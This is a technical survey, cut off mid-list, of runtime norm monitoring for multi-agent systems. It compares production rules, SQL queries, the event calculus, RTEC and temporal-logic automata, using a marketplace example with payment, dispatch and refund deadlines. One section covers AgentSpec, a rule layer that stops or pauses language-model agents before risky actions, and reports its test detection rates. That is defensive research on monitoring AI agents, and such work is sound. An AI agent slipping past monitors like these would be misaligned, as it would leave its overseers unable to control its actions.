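The designer writes this as one rule nested inside another. The outer rule waits for a vehicle to enter during those hours. It identifies the owner, calculates the deadline, and creates a record of the duty together with a time event for the deadline. The inner rule waits for a payment of 6 euros to Milan for that entry. The owner fulfills the duty if the payment comes before the time event and violates it otherwise. The example uses separate variables for the owner and the payer, so a passenger's payment would count too.

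In T-NORM, the designer states which events lead to fulfilment and which lead to violation, rather than labelling a norm as an obligation or a prohibition. The designer can write a prohibition by swapping the two outcomes. Each norm compiles into three production rules: one creates the duty, one responds to the regulated action, and one responds to the deadline. For N1, these would respond to the payment, the dispatch and the passing of hour 48.

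The facts are written in OWL, a standard web language for describing classes of things and how they relate. A program called a reasoner uses these descriptions to infer further facts. For example, if playing an audio file is a kind of use, a prohibition on using the file also covers playing it. In the marketplace, the designer could declare that sending an address is a kind of disclosure, which would have the same effect as C1.

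OWL cannot detect a missed deadline on its own because it makes an open-world assumption, meaning that an absent fact may still be true. If the log contains no payment, OWL cannot conclude that the driver didn't pay. Production rules treat the missing payment as one that did not happen, but they need the time event to trigger the check at the right moment. Whenever new events arrive, the software runs the OWL reasoner, then the production rules, and then waits for the next event.

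T-NORM treats permissions as exceptions to prohibitions, and exemptions as exceptions to obligations. It has three types of exception, which differ in what they block:

- An ambulance entering Milan's traffic area creates no duty to pay, so the exception blocks the activation of the norm.
- Italian libraries may not lend a DVD until two years after its release, but teachers may borrow one earlier. The prohibition is active for that DVD, and the exception stops the loan to a teacher from counting as a violation.
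- A person who tests positive for Covid-19 must stay at home for 15 days but may leave if the house catches fire. Here a separate event, the fire, suspends the norm.

N3 works like the exception for teachers. N2 is already active for order 1 at hour 5, and N3 depends on who receives the message. N3 could not block the activation of N2, because the payment at hour 0 doesn't identify the courier.

A designer could instead add "unless the recipient is the assigned courier" to N2. T-NORM keeps exceptions separate so that a norm does not change while agents are reasoning about it. Exceptions can have their own exceptions. The prototype ran in Java with an existing OWL reasoner and rule engine, but its developers translated the example norms into production rules by hand.

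### When firing order changes the verdict

At hour 5, the seller's message matches both the courier exception and the rule that detects a violation. If the violation rule fires first, it records a violation that the seller did not commit. T-NORM therefore gives exceptions a higher priority than norms, and exceptions to exceptions a higher priority still. Drools has a similar setting called salience, a number attached to each rule, and fires the rule with the highest number first.

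Among rules of equal priority, T-NORM fires the first one listed. According to its paper, this choice cannot affect the final result, because the rules never remove facts about what happened. However, the deadline rule also checks whether the bearer has already fulfilled the duty, which a different rule records. If a dispatch at hour 47 and the time event at hour 48 reach the engine together and the deadline rule fires first, the monitor records a violation and then a fulfilment. Listing the fulfilment rule first avoids this. So does processing every event as soon as it occurs, which the paper assumes.

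Processing events in batches causes a worse problem for the seven rules above. Suppose the marketplace runs its engine at hour 24 and not again until hour 72. At hour 24, N2 becomes active for order 2. By hour 72, working memory contains both the message to the advertiser and the dispatch. Rule 6 can mark N2 as fulfilled because the goods have left, and rules 2 and 5 can mark it as violated because of the message. Whichever verdict comes first removes the instance from the active set and so prevents the other.

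Giving violations a fixed priority would not solve this, because it would also penalise a seller who sent the address after dispatch. The monitor should either process events one at a time in timestamp order or compare the times within the rules. The designer can't assume that the engine preserves the order of events. According to Apache KIE, Drools by default passes facts through its network in batches when the rules run, so it may not process them in the order the program inserted them. The programmer can change this for individual rules.

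### Querying a stored log

A monitor can avoid depending on the order in which rules fire by calculating each norm's state from the log on request. *Custard* (Chopra and Singh, 2016) presents a language for norms that are compiled into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each type of event has its own table with a key and a timestamp. For every norm, the compiler generates a separate query for each stage, such as created, discharged or violated.

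One example is a service that stores patients' health records. Patients can let a third party, such as a health coach, read their data, but the service forbids that party to forward it. Each forwarding record contains the key of the request that supplied the data, and that request contains the key of the patient's consent. A query can follow these keys to identify whose data the coach forwarded and which consent gave the coach access to it.

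For N2, a query would join payments to disclosures by order number. In Custard, an interval that ends with an event returns nothing until that event has occurred, so a query for disclosures "between payment and dispatch" would not find the hour-30 violation until the goods left at hour 60. The designer should instead ask for disclosures after payment, except where dispatch came first, so that the query finds the violation at hour 30.

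Custard does not report a required event as missing until the event's deadline arrives. Custard's intervals exclude their last moment, so a dispatch at exactly hour 48 would be late.

Chopra and Singh prove that once a query has found a violation, later queries will find it as well, a property they call stability. The proof shows for each construct in the language that adding later events never removes an earlier result. It relies on the log being complete up to each deadline. If a courier's record of a dispatch at hour 47 reached the database at hour 49, a violation that the monitor had reported at hour 48 would disappear from the results.

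Stability also means that a repair doesn't erase the violation. Order 1 would still count as a violation of N1 after the refund at hour 70, unlike in the seven-rule monitor. Queries can also count violations. In one of Custard's examples, the service must declare a third party out of compliance if that party breaks the forwarding rule more than twice in a year.

This query would be hard to write by hand, because one four-line authorisation in Custard compiles into dozens of lines of SQL, with queries nested several levels deep. A query also does nothing until somebody runs it, so the marketplace would still need a scheduled job to detect a missed deadline on time.

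### AgentSpec: rules for language-model agents

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, apply if-then rules to agents built on language models. An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a list of checks and a response. In their opening example, an agent is about to transfer money. If the recipient is not a family member, the rule pauses the agent and asks the user to confirm. N2 could look like this:

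```
rule @keep_address_private
trigger SendMessage
check
  contains_buyer_address
  order_is_paid
  !order_is_dispatched
  !recipient_is_assigned_courier
enforce
  stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and the response applies only if every check is true. Each check is a Python function that receives the user's request and the agent's history. AgentSpec does not keep sets of active or violated norm instances, so the programmer must write code to work out which order a message concerns and whether the buyer has paid.

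The software connects to the agent's main loop at three points: before an action runs, after its result comes back, and when the agent finishes its task. It can respond by stopping the agent, asking the user, running a different action, or reporting the problem to the language model so that the model can choose another step. Stopping the agent at hour 30 would protect the address, but it would end the whole run, and the agent could not dispatch order 2. Letting the model choose another step might therefore suit the marketplace better. None of the built-in triggers is a clock, so AgentSpec fits N2 more naturally than N1.

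Wang and colleagues tested their hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. The first, which wrote and ran computer code, received 750 risky instructions from an existing test set, 30 in each of 25 categories. It tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these. The paper reports a detection rate of over 90%, which is correct if you exclude two categories in which the agent's code lacked the intended fault. The rules then caught 333 of 364 cases, or 91%. Of the 31 misses, 22 involved side-channel vulnerabilities, where a program reveals secrets indirectly, for example through how long it takes to run.

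The researchers then inspected the flagged code and judged 58 of the 333 cases harmless, including all 24 programs flagged for rebuilding stored data in an unsafe way. Since every instruction in the test was meant to be risky, the results do not show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

The second agent controlled a robotic arm, and its test did include safe tasks. Without rules, it completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks, depending on the type of hazard, compared with none when the rules were applied. One rule, which allowed the agent to pour liquids only onto objects on an approved list, blocked 96 dangerous scenarios. With the rules, the agent's success on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%.

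The third was a self-driving system. Once the rules were in force, it broke no traffic laws in eight test scenarios, but that is too few to support a general claim about its driving.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. On new cases, these rules flagged 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robotic arm, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% (the share of flagged cases that were dangerous) and a recall of 70.96% (the share of dangerous cases that the rules flagged). It also describes the 95.56% as the share of dangerous cases stopped, which contradicts the recall figure. One generated rule banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

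### Monitoring at every step or alongside the agents

AgentSpec delays each action until it has checked the rules. The check took about 3 milliseconds for the coding agent, whose runs averaged 25 seconds, and about 1 millisecond for the robotic arm, whose runs averaged 10 seconds. The check times exclude waiting for a user's answer or for a language model to reconsider its plan, either of which could take much longer.

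A monitor can instead run alongside the agents and read events as they come in. Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues separate their monitor from the agents' reasoning, so a third party can run it without access to the agents' code. The agents do not have to wait for the monitor, but by the time it reports the violation at hour 30, the advertiser already has the address.

Drools supports both arrangements. In its passive mode, the rules run only when a program calls them, which suits checking each action before it happens. The marketplace would also have to call the rules when a deadline passes.

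In active mode, the rules run continuously in a separate thread, so the engine may react before the program has finished adding related facts. For example, the assignment of a courier and the message to that courier may reach the marketplace together. If the engine processes the message first, it may report a violation that N3 should have prevented. Drools lets the program submit several facts as one group so that the engine processes them together.

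The marketplace can check messages before the seller sends them, because nobody can take back an address once it has been disclosed. It can also run the rules for N1 and N4, which blocking cannot enforce, alongside the agents.

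## How does the event calculus track duties over time?

The event calculus is a logical method for reasoning about events and their effects, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. It attaches a time to every statement, which avoids a problem with production systems. They work on a store of current facts, so their results can depend on when the engine runs and which rule fires first. Programmers usually run the event calculus in a logic programming language such as Prolog, which derives conclusions from the rules they write.

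The calculus deals with events and fluents. A fluent is a property whose value can change over time, such as "the seller owes a refund for order 1". Events start and end fluents, and a fluent keeps its value until an event changes it. The core predicates are:

| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| happensAt(E, T) | Event E occurs at time T |
| initiatedAt(F=V, T) | A period in which fluent F has value V starts at time T |
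| terminatedAt(F=V, T) | Such a period ends at time T |
| holdsAt(F=V, T) | F has value V at time T |
| holdsFor(F=V, I) | I lists all the unbroken periods in which F has value V |

The log supplies the happensAt facts. The designer writes the rules for initiatedAt and terminatedAt, because these depend on the application. Rules that are the same for every application then produce holdsAt and holdsFor.

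### The persistence rule

Mantenoglou (2024), in *Reasoning over Complex Temporal Specifications and Noisy Data Streams*, gives the general rules for a version in which time consists of whole numbers. Lightly reworded, the main ones are:

```
holdsAt(F=V, T) if
    initiatedAt(F=V, S), and S < T,
    and not broken(F=V, S, T).

broken(F=V, S, T) if
    terminatedAt(F=V, X), and S < X < T.

broken(F=V, S, T) if
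    initiatedAt(F=W, X), and W ≠ V, and S < X < T.
```

Under the first rule, a fluent has a value now if something started that value earlier and nothing has broken it since. Under the other two, a value is broken when an event ends it or starts a different value for the same fluent. For example, when the status of an order becomes "violated", it stops being "pending" without a separate rule to end that value.

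The word "not" stands for negation as failure, so the program treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it. The program concludes that the seller still owes a refund at hour 60 because it finds no event that ended the duty. As with production rules, if the seller paid the refund but the log omitted it, the program would wrongly conclude that the seller still owed it.

### Computing N4

The marketplace can write N4 with two fluents. One records that an order is awaiting dispatch, and the other records that the seller owes a refund. The event deadline(O) is a clock signal that occurs 48 hours after the buyer pays for order O.

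```
initiatedAt(awaiting(O)=true, T)  if happensAt(pay(O), T).
terminatedAt(awaiting(O)=true, T) if happensAt(dispatch(O), T).

initiatedAt(owes_refund(O)=true, T) if
    happensAt(deadline(O), T),
    and holdsAt(awaiting(O)=true, T),
    and not happensAt(dispatch(O), T).

terminatedAt(owes_refund(O)=true, T) if
    happensAt(refund(O), T).
```

For order 1, the program reasons as follows:

1. The payment at hour 0 starts the wait for dispatch, and the dispatch at hour 50 ends it. The order is therefore awaiting dispatch from hour 1 to hour 50.
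2. The clock signal comes at hour 48. The order is still awaiting dispatch and the log contains no dispatch at that hour, so the duty to refund starts.
3. The refund at hour 70 ends the duty.

The seller owes the refund at every hour from 49 to 70, which Mantenoglou would write as the interval (48, 70]. Hour 48 is outside the interval because the persistence rule requires the duty to start before T. For order 2, the clock signal comes at hour 68, but the seller dispatched the goods at hour 60, so no duty to refund starts.

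Without the condition "not happensAt(dispatch(O), T)", a seller who dispatches on time at exactly hour 48 would owe a refund, because the order still counts as awaiting dispatch at that hour.

The interval shows when the duty ended, but not whether the seller met it in time. Checking that takes one more rule. A second clock signal triggers this rule 24 hours after the first, and the seller has violated N4 if it still owes the refund at that point and does not pay it in that hour. At hour 72 the duty no longer holds, so the seller has complied with N4.

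Timestamps also solve the batch problem that affected the seven production rules. N2 was in force for order 2 from hour 21 to hour 60, so the message to the advertiser, timestamped hour 30, is a violation even if the program reads the dispatch first.

### Norm states as fluents

A designer can also store the state of a whole norm instance in one fluent with several values. In *Run-time Verification of MSMAS Norms Using Event Calculus*, Elakehal, Montali and Padget use the values pending, satisfied and violated. Their norms relate pairs of goals, roles, activities or messages. For example, an agent must spend at least 1,500 time units as a team leader before becoming a manager. If it becomes a manager sooner, the norm's state changes from pending to violated.

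A violated norm stays violated in this scheme, so N4 would have to be a separate norm, as it is in the marketplace. The scheme can also date missed deadlines too late. Its deadline rule changes a norm's state to violated if the norm is still pending after the permitted delay, but the rule has no clock event of its own and applies only when the next event of any kind occurs. In the marketplace log, the first event after hour 48 is the late dispatch at hour 50, so the monitor would date the violation to hour 50. If N4's 24 hours ran from then, a refund at hour 73 would count as on time. Regular clock signals remove the problem.

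### Power, permission, obligation and sanction

Some actions take effect only if the right person performs them. Anyone can say "the ballot is closed", but the ballot closes only if the chair says it. The chair has institutional power, which is the ability to create a fact, such as the ballot being closed, by performing an action. Institutional power is related to the constitutive rules of the previous section, since the chair's words count as closing the ballot.

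In *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2009), Artikis and Sergot use the event calculus to represent agents' powers, permissions and obligations, and the sanctions for breaking the rules. Each is a fluent, so the agents' actions can start and end it. A monitor can then compute the periods in which an agent had the power to close a ballot or was obliged to pay.

Power and permission differ because an agent can have one without the other. In the voting rules that Kouvaras and colleagues use as a reference, a motion changes from "voting" to "voted" when the chair closes the ballot, provided that voting is under way. The rule does not depend on how long the chair has waited, so a chair who closes the ballot too early still ends the vote, but also does something forbidden. If a member without the chair's role tries to close the ballot, the motion's status does not change.

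A system that merged power and permission would get one of these cases wrong. If it ignored every forbidden action, the chair's early closure of the ballot would have no effect, so members could keep voting and there would be no closure to punish. If it treated every action without effect as a violation, it would penalise a member for a harmless mistake. The designer can still make ineffective attempts punishable by adding a separate rule.

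The distinction matters for N3, which lets the seller disclose an address to the assigned courier. Only the marketplace has the power to assign one. If the seller announces that the advertiser is now its courier, the announcement has no effect, and sending the advertiser the address still violates N2. If a marketplace employee assigns a courier that company policy forbids, the assignment is still valid. The seller may send the address, but the employee has violated the policy.

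An agent's power can depend on what other agents do. In an argumentation protocol that Kouvaras and colleagues describe, two agents take turns claiming, denying or conceding points. A concession made out of turn is open to objection and can lead to a sanction, but it still takes effect if nobody objects.

NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods, includes obligations and sanctions. When a consumer accepts a merchant's quote in time, a contract begins and the consumer becomes obliged to send a payment order. Agents that fail to meet their obligations can be temporarily suspended, which stops them from receiving new contracts.

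### Commitments between agents

The obligations above come from the rules of an institution, whereas a social commitment is a duty that one agent, the debtor, owes to another, the creditor. Yolum and Singh (2004) represent commitments as fluents in *Reasoning about Commitments in the Event Calculus*. In a conditional commitment, the debtor promises to bring something about if a condition comes true. Once the condition is true, the commitment becomes unconditional, and the debtor discharges it by doing what it promised.

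A seller's offer could create a conditional commitment to dispatch an order if the buyer pays. The payment at hour 0 would make the commitment unconditional, much as it activates N1. The main difference from N1 is that the creditor (here, the buyer) can release the debtor (the seller). For example, a buyer going on holiday could release the seller from sending the goods this week. Under N1 as written, the monitor would still report a violation at hour 48, because N1 has no exception for a release. The debtor can also delegate a commitment to another agent, and the creditor can assign the benefit to someone else.

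Commitments give messages a meaning that does not depend on a fixed sequence of steps. In NetBill, a merchant who sends a quote commits to delivering the goods if the consumer agrees to pay. Agents can therefore skip or reorder steps, as long as they discharge every commitment.

Chesani and colleagues developed the Reactive Event Calculus to update such fluents as events arrive, and used it in ComMon, a tool that monitors commitments with deadlines. ComMon tracks each commitment through states such as active, satisfied and violated. Elakehal and colleagues' rules for changing a norm's state come from the same line of work.

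The Reactive Event Calculus stores the intervals it has computed and revises them when a new event affects them. *Reactive Reasoning with the Event Calculus* (Artikis, Sergot and Paliouras, 2015) describes the computation this requires in the Cached Event Calculus, the earlier system on which the Reactive Event Calculus builds. Whenever an interval changes, the program must check every fluent that might depend on it, then every fluent that depends on those. Suppose a courier's record shows that order 1 really left at hour 47. The wait for dispatch now ends at hour 47, so the clock signal at hour 48 no longer starts a duty to refund, and the program must delete that duty too. These checks take a lot of computation when many rules depend on each other.

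### Expectations in SCIFF

SCIFF, another logic programming framework for monitoring agents, works with expectations instead of fluents. H(e, T) records that event *e* happened at time T. A positive expectation, E(e, T), means that the event should happen, and a negative expectation, EN(e, T), means that it should not. Rules produce expectations from the events that have happened so far. N1 could look like this:

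```
H(pay(O), T1)  →  E(dispatch(O), T2) and T2 ≤ T1 + 48
```

The payment at hour 0 creates an expectation of a dispatch by hour 48. No dispatch matches this expectation in time, so the seller violates it. For N2, a payment would create a negative expectation of any disclosure before dispatch, except to the courier. The message at hour 30 would violate it. A positive expectation without a deadline remains open until somebody declares the log complete.

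Keeping N1 and N4 separate is safer than combining them in one SCIFF rule. SCIFF rules can list alternatives, so a combined rule could expect, after payment, either a dispatch within 48 hours or a refund between hours 48 and 72. Order 1 satisfies this rule, but the monitor then has no record of the late dispatch. A seller who refunded the fee and kept the goods would also satisfy it. The design method of Elakehal and colleagues can export its specifications to SCIFF, so designers need not choose between fluents and expectations at the start of a project.

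### Intervals and windows in RTEC

The persistence rule is easy to read but slow to run as written, because the program searches back through the log each time it is asked about a fluent. The Run-Time Event Calculus, or RTEC, computes whole intervals instead. For each fluent, it finds all the points where a value starts or ends, then pairs each start with the first end that follows, ignoring any further starts in between. Once RTEC has stored the interval (48, 70] for the duty to refund, it can check that interval to tell whether the duty holds at any given hour.

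The designer can also define a fluent by combining the intervals of others. RTEC provides union, intersection and relative complement, which removes one set of intervals from another. For example, relative complement can define when sending order 1's address to its courier is banned. N2 is in force for the order from hour 1 to hour 50, and the courier's assignment holds from hour 4 onwards. Removing the second period from the first leaves the ban in place for hours 1 to 3, so the message at hour 5 is allowed.

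Such definitions can be much shorter. Artikis and colleagues give the example of recognising two people walking together on surveillance video. Listing everything that could start or end this activity takes six rules, but a single rule can instead intersect the intervals when the first person is walking, when the second is walking, and when they are close together.

RTEC runs at set times and considers only the events in a recent window. Suppose the marketplace runs it every 12 hours with a 24-hour window. At hour 72, the window covers hours 49 to 72, so RTEC has discarded the payment at hour 0 and the clock signal at hour 48. However, it keeps the starting point of any period still open when the window begins, including the duty to refund that began at hour 48. It then finds the refund at hour 70 and closes the interval. The amount of computation in each run depends on the size of the window,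 not the length of the full log. A window longer than the gap between runs also lets RTEC include events that arrive late.

Within each window, RTEC discards the old intervals and recomputes them. Artikis and colleagues found this simpler and faster than tracing the effects of every correction. *Incremental Event Calculus for Run-Time Reasoning* (Tsilionis, Artikis and Paliouras, 2022) later presented an incremental version that was faster than RTEC in many practical cases.

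RTEC first computes fluents that depend only on events, such as the wait for dispatch, then fluents that depend on those fluents, such as the duty to refund. It stores the results at each level, so it never computes the wait for dispatch twice.

### When definitions go round in a circle

Working level by level fails if two fluents depend on each other. In NetBill, an agent can receive a contract only if it is not suspended, and it may be suspended for breaking a contract. The marketplace would have the same problem if it barred sellers who owed refunds from taking new orders. Whether a seller could take a new order would depend on whether it owed refunds, which would depend on its earlier orders.

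Circular rules of this kind can give a logic program more than one possible answer. If the only rules are "*a* holds if *b* does not" and "*b* holds if *a* does not", either *a* or *b* could hold. Time removes this ambiguity in the marketplace, because an order today depends on a refund the seller already owed, not on one that today's order might cause. The program can therefore work out what holds in each hour before it moves to the next.

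This works only if a fluent's value at an hour depends only on earlier hours, as it does in Mantenoglou's persistence rule. Artikis and colleagues write intervals differently, including the first hour and excluding the last, so the duty to refund would run from hour 48 to hour 69. A designer using that convention might write the rule "a refund ends the duty if the duty holds at that time". At hour 70, the refund would then end the duty only if the duty still held, and the duty would still hold only if the refund had not ended it. The 2015 version of RTEC avoids this contradiction by banning all circular definitions.

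Mantenoglou, Pitsikalis and Artikis (2022), in *Stream Reasoning with Cycles*, extended RTEC to allow cycles. Their main example is a motion that goes from proposed to voting, then to voted, then to null, after which an agent can propose it again. To decide whether a new proposal is valid, the program must check whether the motion's status is null. That depends on the last declared result, which depends on the close of the ballot, and so on. A simple program traces this chain back to the start of the window for every proposal.

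The extended version stores the status at each time it has already checked. If the stored status at time 4 is null and another proposal arrives at time 5, it examines only what happened from time 4 onward. In the worst case, the work grows in proportion to the length of the window. Without the stored results, it grows with the square of that length, multiplied by the number of values in the circle.

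The researchers stopped any run that took more than 10 seconds per window. With windows of 80 time-points, which contained about 4,000 inputs in the voting test and 106,000 in the NetBill test, the version without stored results exceeded this limit in both tests. The version with stored results kept working, and it produced the same intervals wherever both versions finished.

### Effects that come later

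The rules for N4 rely on an outside clock to announce each deadline. Mantenoglou's thesis presents an extension, RTEC→, in which the designer can state the delay directly:

```
initiatedAt(n1(O)=pending, T) if happensAt(pay(O), T).

initiatedAt(n1(O)=fulfilled, T) if
    happensAt(dispatch(O), T),
    and holdsAt(n1(O)=pending, T).

fi(n1(O)=pending, n1(O)=violated, 48).
```

Under the last line (fi stands for "future initiation"), N1 becomes violated 48 hours after it becomes pending, unless its state changes first. For order 2, the dispatch at hour 60 changes the state to fulfilled and cancels the violation due at hour 68. For order 1, nothing changes the state before hour 48, so the violation takes effect.

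The check for a cancellation does not include the final hour. A dispatch at exactly hour 48 would therefore be too late to cancel the violation, and both values would start at the same time. A designer who wants to count such a dispatch as on time could measure time in minutes and make the delay one minute longer.

An optional setting lets a repeated start postpone the effect. Ship monitoring needs this setting because a vessel trawling for fish turns repeatedly, and the activity ends 10 minutes after the last turn. The marketplace should leave the setting off for N1, because a duplicate payment message would otherwise give the seller another 48 hours.

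Delayed effects are hard to handle with windows, because the payment may have left the window by the time its effect is due. With a 24-hour window, the run at hour 48 no longer includes the payment at hour 0. RTEC→ solves this by storing a provisional event for hour 48. When that hour falls inside the window, the program checks whether N1 is still pending and, if so, records the violation.

The delayed value must belong to the same fluent as the original one. A delay can therefore change N1 from pending to violated, but it can't directly create N4, the duty to refund, because that is a different fluent. The designer needs an ordinary rule that starts N4 when N1 becomes violated, and can then give N4 its own 24-hour delay.

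### How fast is it?

The largest tests used position signals from ships. In the 2022 study, one dataset contained 18 million signals from 5,000 vessels near the French port of Brest. A 16-hour window held about 42,000 events, which RTEC processed in just over 1.5 seconds on one core of a desktop computer. A second dataset covered all European seas, with 55 million signals from 34,000 vessels in one month. A 16-hour window of this data contained about 1.4 million events and took just under three minutes. RTEC was detecting activities such as fishing and towing, but it tracks duties in the same way, by finding when each fluent starts and ends.

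Mantenoglou and colleagues also compared their version of RTEC with jREC, an implementation of the Reactive Event Calculus. Both programs computed the status of motions in the voting protocol, on windows of 800 to 6,400 events. RTEC's time barely changed as the number of events grew, while jREC's rose considerably. The test used only one fluent, whose definition is circular, and the new version was designed to handle circular definitions. The test does not show how the two programs would compare on N1 to N4, which have no circular definitions. On two other tasks without circular definitions, the new version took about as long as the original RTEC, so support for them adds little running time when a designer does not need it.

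In *Reasoning over Streams of Events with Delayed Effects*, Mantenoglou, Pitsikalis and Artikis compared RTEC→ with six other systems, including two variants of jREC. The systems tracked NetBill quotes that first approach their expiry and then lapse, which resembles a norm with a deadline. Some runs contained only 10 to 80 events, and others 4,000 to 32,000. RTEC→ was faster by orders of magnitude, and in several tests other systems could not handle the larger inputs. These results matter for marketplaces too, because every open order carries at least one deadline. However, the new algorithms are not yet optimised for events that arrive out of order, which will be common in a marketplace that receives records from many couriers.

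All these comparisons come from RTEC's developers, and the voting and NetBill logs were synthetic. The code and most of the data are public, so others can repeat the tests. Writing the rules may be a greater obstacle than speed, since few people who run marketplaces can do it. Kouvaras and colleagues have developed genRTEC, a method that uses language models to translate plain descriptions into RTEC rules.

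## When do automata or temporal logic serve better than rules?

Production rules and the event calculus require a designer to specify how each event changes the state of a norm. With temporal logic, the designer writes a formula that describes the acceptable traces, and software works out the changes. This is convenient for norms about the order of events, where one short formula can replace several rules.

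Linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, adds operators for time to ordinary logic. At each step of a trace, some basic statements are true, such as "the seller dispatches the order". The most useful operators for norms are "always", "eventually" and "until":

| Formula | Meaning | Example | What a finite trace can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| G *p* (always) | *p* is true at every step from now on | The seller never discloses the address | Violation only |
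| F *p* (eventually) | *p* is true now or at some later step | The seller dispatches the order at some point | Fulfilment only |
| *p* U *q* (until) | *q* is true now or later, and *p* is true at every step before that | The marketplace stays open until the seller dispatches | Either |

LTL defines truth for infinite traces, but a monitor has only the beginning of one. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart therefore judge a finite trace by its possible continuations. The verdict is "true" if every continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

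### Rewriting the formula after each event

Suppose the seller must dispatch an order before the marketplace closes for the day. In LTL, this is (not close) U dispatch.

A monitor can check it by progression, which means rewriting the formula after each event into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, give the rules, of which these are the main ones:

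```
prg(p)     = true if p holds at this step, otherwise false
prg(G p)   = prg(p) and G p
prg(F p)   = prg(p) or F p
prg(p U q) = prg(q) or (prg(p) and p U q)
```

By the last rule, an "until" formula is satisfied if *q* happens now. Otherwise, *p* must hold now and the whole formula carries over to the next step. For the closing-time norm, this gives:

| Event | Calculation | Remaining formula | Verdict |
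|---|---|---|---|
| Seller prints a label | false or (true and the formula) | (not close) U dispatch | Not yet known |
| Seller dispatches the order | true or (true and the formula) | true | Fulfilled |
| Marketplace closes before dispatch | false or (false and the formula) | false | Violated |

N1 has the same form, (not deadline) U dispatch, if a clock signal at the 48-hour deadline replaces closing time. The monitor can start a copy of this formula at each payment. The copy for order 1 becomes false at hour 48, and the copy for order 2 becomes true at hour 60.

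The designer could instead write one permanent formula, G(if pay, then (not deadline) U dispatch). This would also become false at hour 48 for order 1, but it could never become true for order 2, because the buyer might pay again and the seller might then miss the deadline. A marketplace that wants to record fulfilments therefore needs a separate copy of (not deadline) U dispatch for each norm instance.

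Progression sometimes reaches a verdict later than it could. Suppose one norm requires the seller to dispatch an order eventually and another forbids the seller from ever dispatching it. No trace can satisfy both, but progression leaves the combined formula unchanged at every step without a dispatch, so the verdict stays "not yet known". Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and cite earlier researchers who found such cases rare in real specifications.

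### Turning a formula into an automaton

An automaton is a set of states connected by arrows, and each event moves it along an arrow. Bauer and colleagues build one automaton that accepts a finite trace if some continuation satisfies the formula, and a second that accepts the trace if some continuation violates the formula. The verdict is "false" if the first automaton rejects the trace, "true" if the second rejects it, and "not yet known" if both accept it.

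They then merge the two automata into one monitor with as few states as possible. The monitor for the closing-time norm has three states, one for each verdict. Their example norm, that a C++ program must not start a thread until it has finished initialising, has the same form.

This monitor gives every verdict as early as the trace allows, so it would report the two contradictory dispatch norms as violated from the start. It makes only one move per event. The heavy computation comes earlier, when the software builds the automaton. Translating the formula can cause exponential growth, and making the result deterministic (so that each event leads to exactly one state) can cause it again. For a formula of size *n*, the number of states can grow like 2^(2^*n*), which is over four billion when *n* is 5. No method of building a single deterministic automaton can avoid this growth in the worst case.

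In practice the monitors are usually small. Bauer and colleagues tested 97 LTL formulas from a public collection of software specifications. For the 54 that a monitor could usefully check, the number of states was about equal to the formula's length, and almost all of the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. The software can also skip the second step and track all the states the automaton might be in, which saves memory but takes more work per event.

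### Properties that no finite trace can settle

For the other 43 formulas (44 by a later count in the same paper), the software produced a monitor with one state, which always returned "not yet known". A marketplace norm that leads to such a monitor is "whenever a buyer pays, the seller eventually dispatches", or G(if pay, then F dispatch). The monitor can never confirm a violation, because a late seller can still dispatch, or confirm compliance, because a seller who has dispatched every order so far may ignore the next payment.

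Alamdari and colleagues open with the rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice. As with the duty to hand out a receipt, a monitor can detect a violation only if the rule sets a deadline. A designer can find norms that lack a needed deadline before deployment by building the automaton and checking whether it can ever reach a verdict other than "not yet known".

For some formulas, a verdict is possible at the start of a trace but becomes impossible partway through, whatever events follow. Bauer and colleagues call the trace "ugly" from that point, and the monitor can stop. They also proposed a four-valued logic that distinguishes between such traces. Progression is a simpler way to do this for the marketplace norm, because the remaining formula includes F dispatch only while the seller still has to dispatch.

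### Norms as transition networks

A designer can also specify the automaton directly. *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, by Modgil, Oren and colleagues, extends a framework first published in 2009 that represents every norm as a network with the same five states: abstract, activated, violated, not violated and expired. The labels on the arrows between states come from the norm's activation condition, the condition it requires, and its expiry condition.

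N1 requires that the seller has dispatched the order or that at most 48 hours have passed since payment. It expires once the seller dispatches or more than 48 hours have passed. When the buyer pays for order 1, the monitor copies the network, fills in the order number and the time, and moves the copy to "activated" and then to "not violated". After hour 48, this copy moves to "violated" and then to "expired". The copy for order 2 goes straight from "not violated" to "expired" at hour 60, so the monitor reports that the seller fulfilled the norm.

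The monitor must check for violation before it checks for expiry. After hour 48, the expiry arrow also applies to order 1, and taking it first would record a missed deadline as a fulfilment. Modgil and colleagues illustrate the problem with a traffic warden who leaves an illegally parked car without posting a penalty notice or calling a tow truck.

Some norms can switch back and forth between "violated" and "not violated". A driver who must keep left is in violation only while driving on the right. If the driver returns to the left before stopping, the network is in the "not violated" state when it expires, and the final report records a fulfilment. The operator therefore also needs to keep the earlier violation notices.

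Each label also names the observer that must report the fact. Modgil and colleagues explain why with the example of a buyer who owes a supplier money. If the monitor relied on the supplier to report payments, the supplier could conceal one and have the buyer punished. If it accepted the buyer's message that the money had been sent, the buyer could avoid punishment without paying. The participants therefore agree in advance what counts as fulfilment and whom they trust to report it, such as a bank. *Monitoring and Explanation of Contract Execution* (Meneguzzi, Miles and colleagues, 2009) argues that trusted observers give some assurance that reported violations match real ones. That assurance depends on whether the observers deserve the trust.

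The demonstration used an aircraft-engine repair contract between two fictional companies. Rolling Royce, a manufacturer, sends engines to Heathhedge, a service site at an airport. Heathhedge must repair an engine within seven days, must not order parts from the supplier Cmans, and may order them from another supplier, Loylands. Such limits on suppliers can come from the airline that flies the engine.

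Modgil and colleagues ran four scripted scenarios in which a minute stood for a day and the repair order arrived at 13:00:

- Heathhedge reported the repair at 13:04, and the monitor recorded a fulfilment.
- No repair report had arrived by 13:08, and the monitor recorded a violation.
- Heathhedge ordered a bearing from Cmans, which violated the prohibition.
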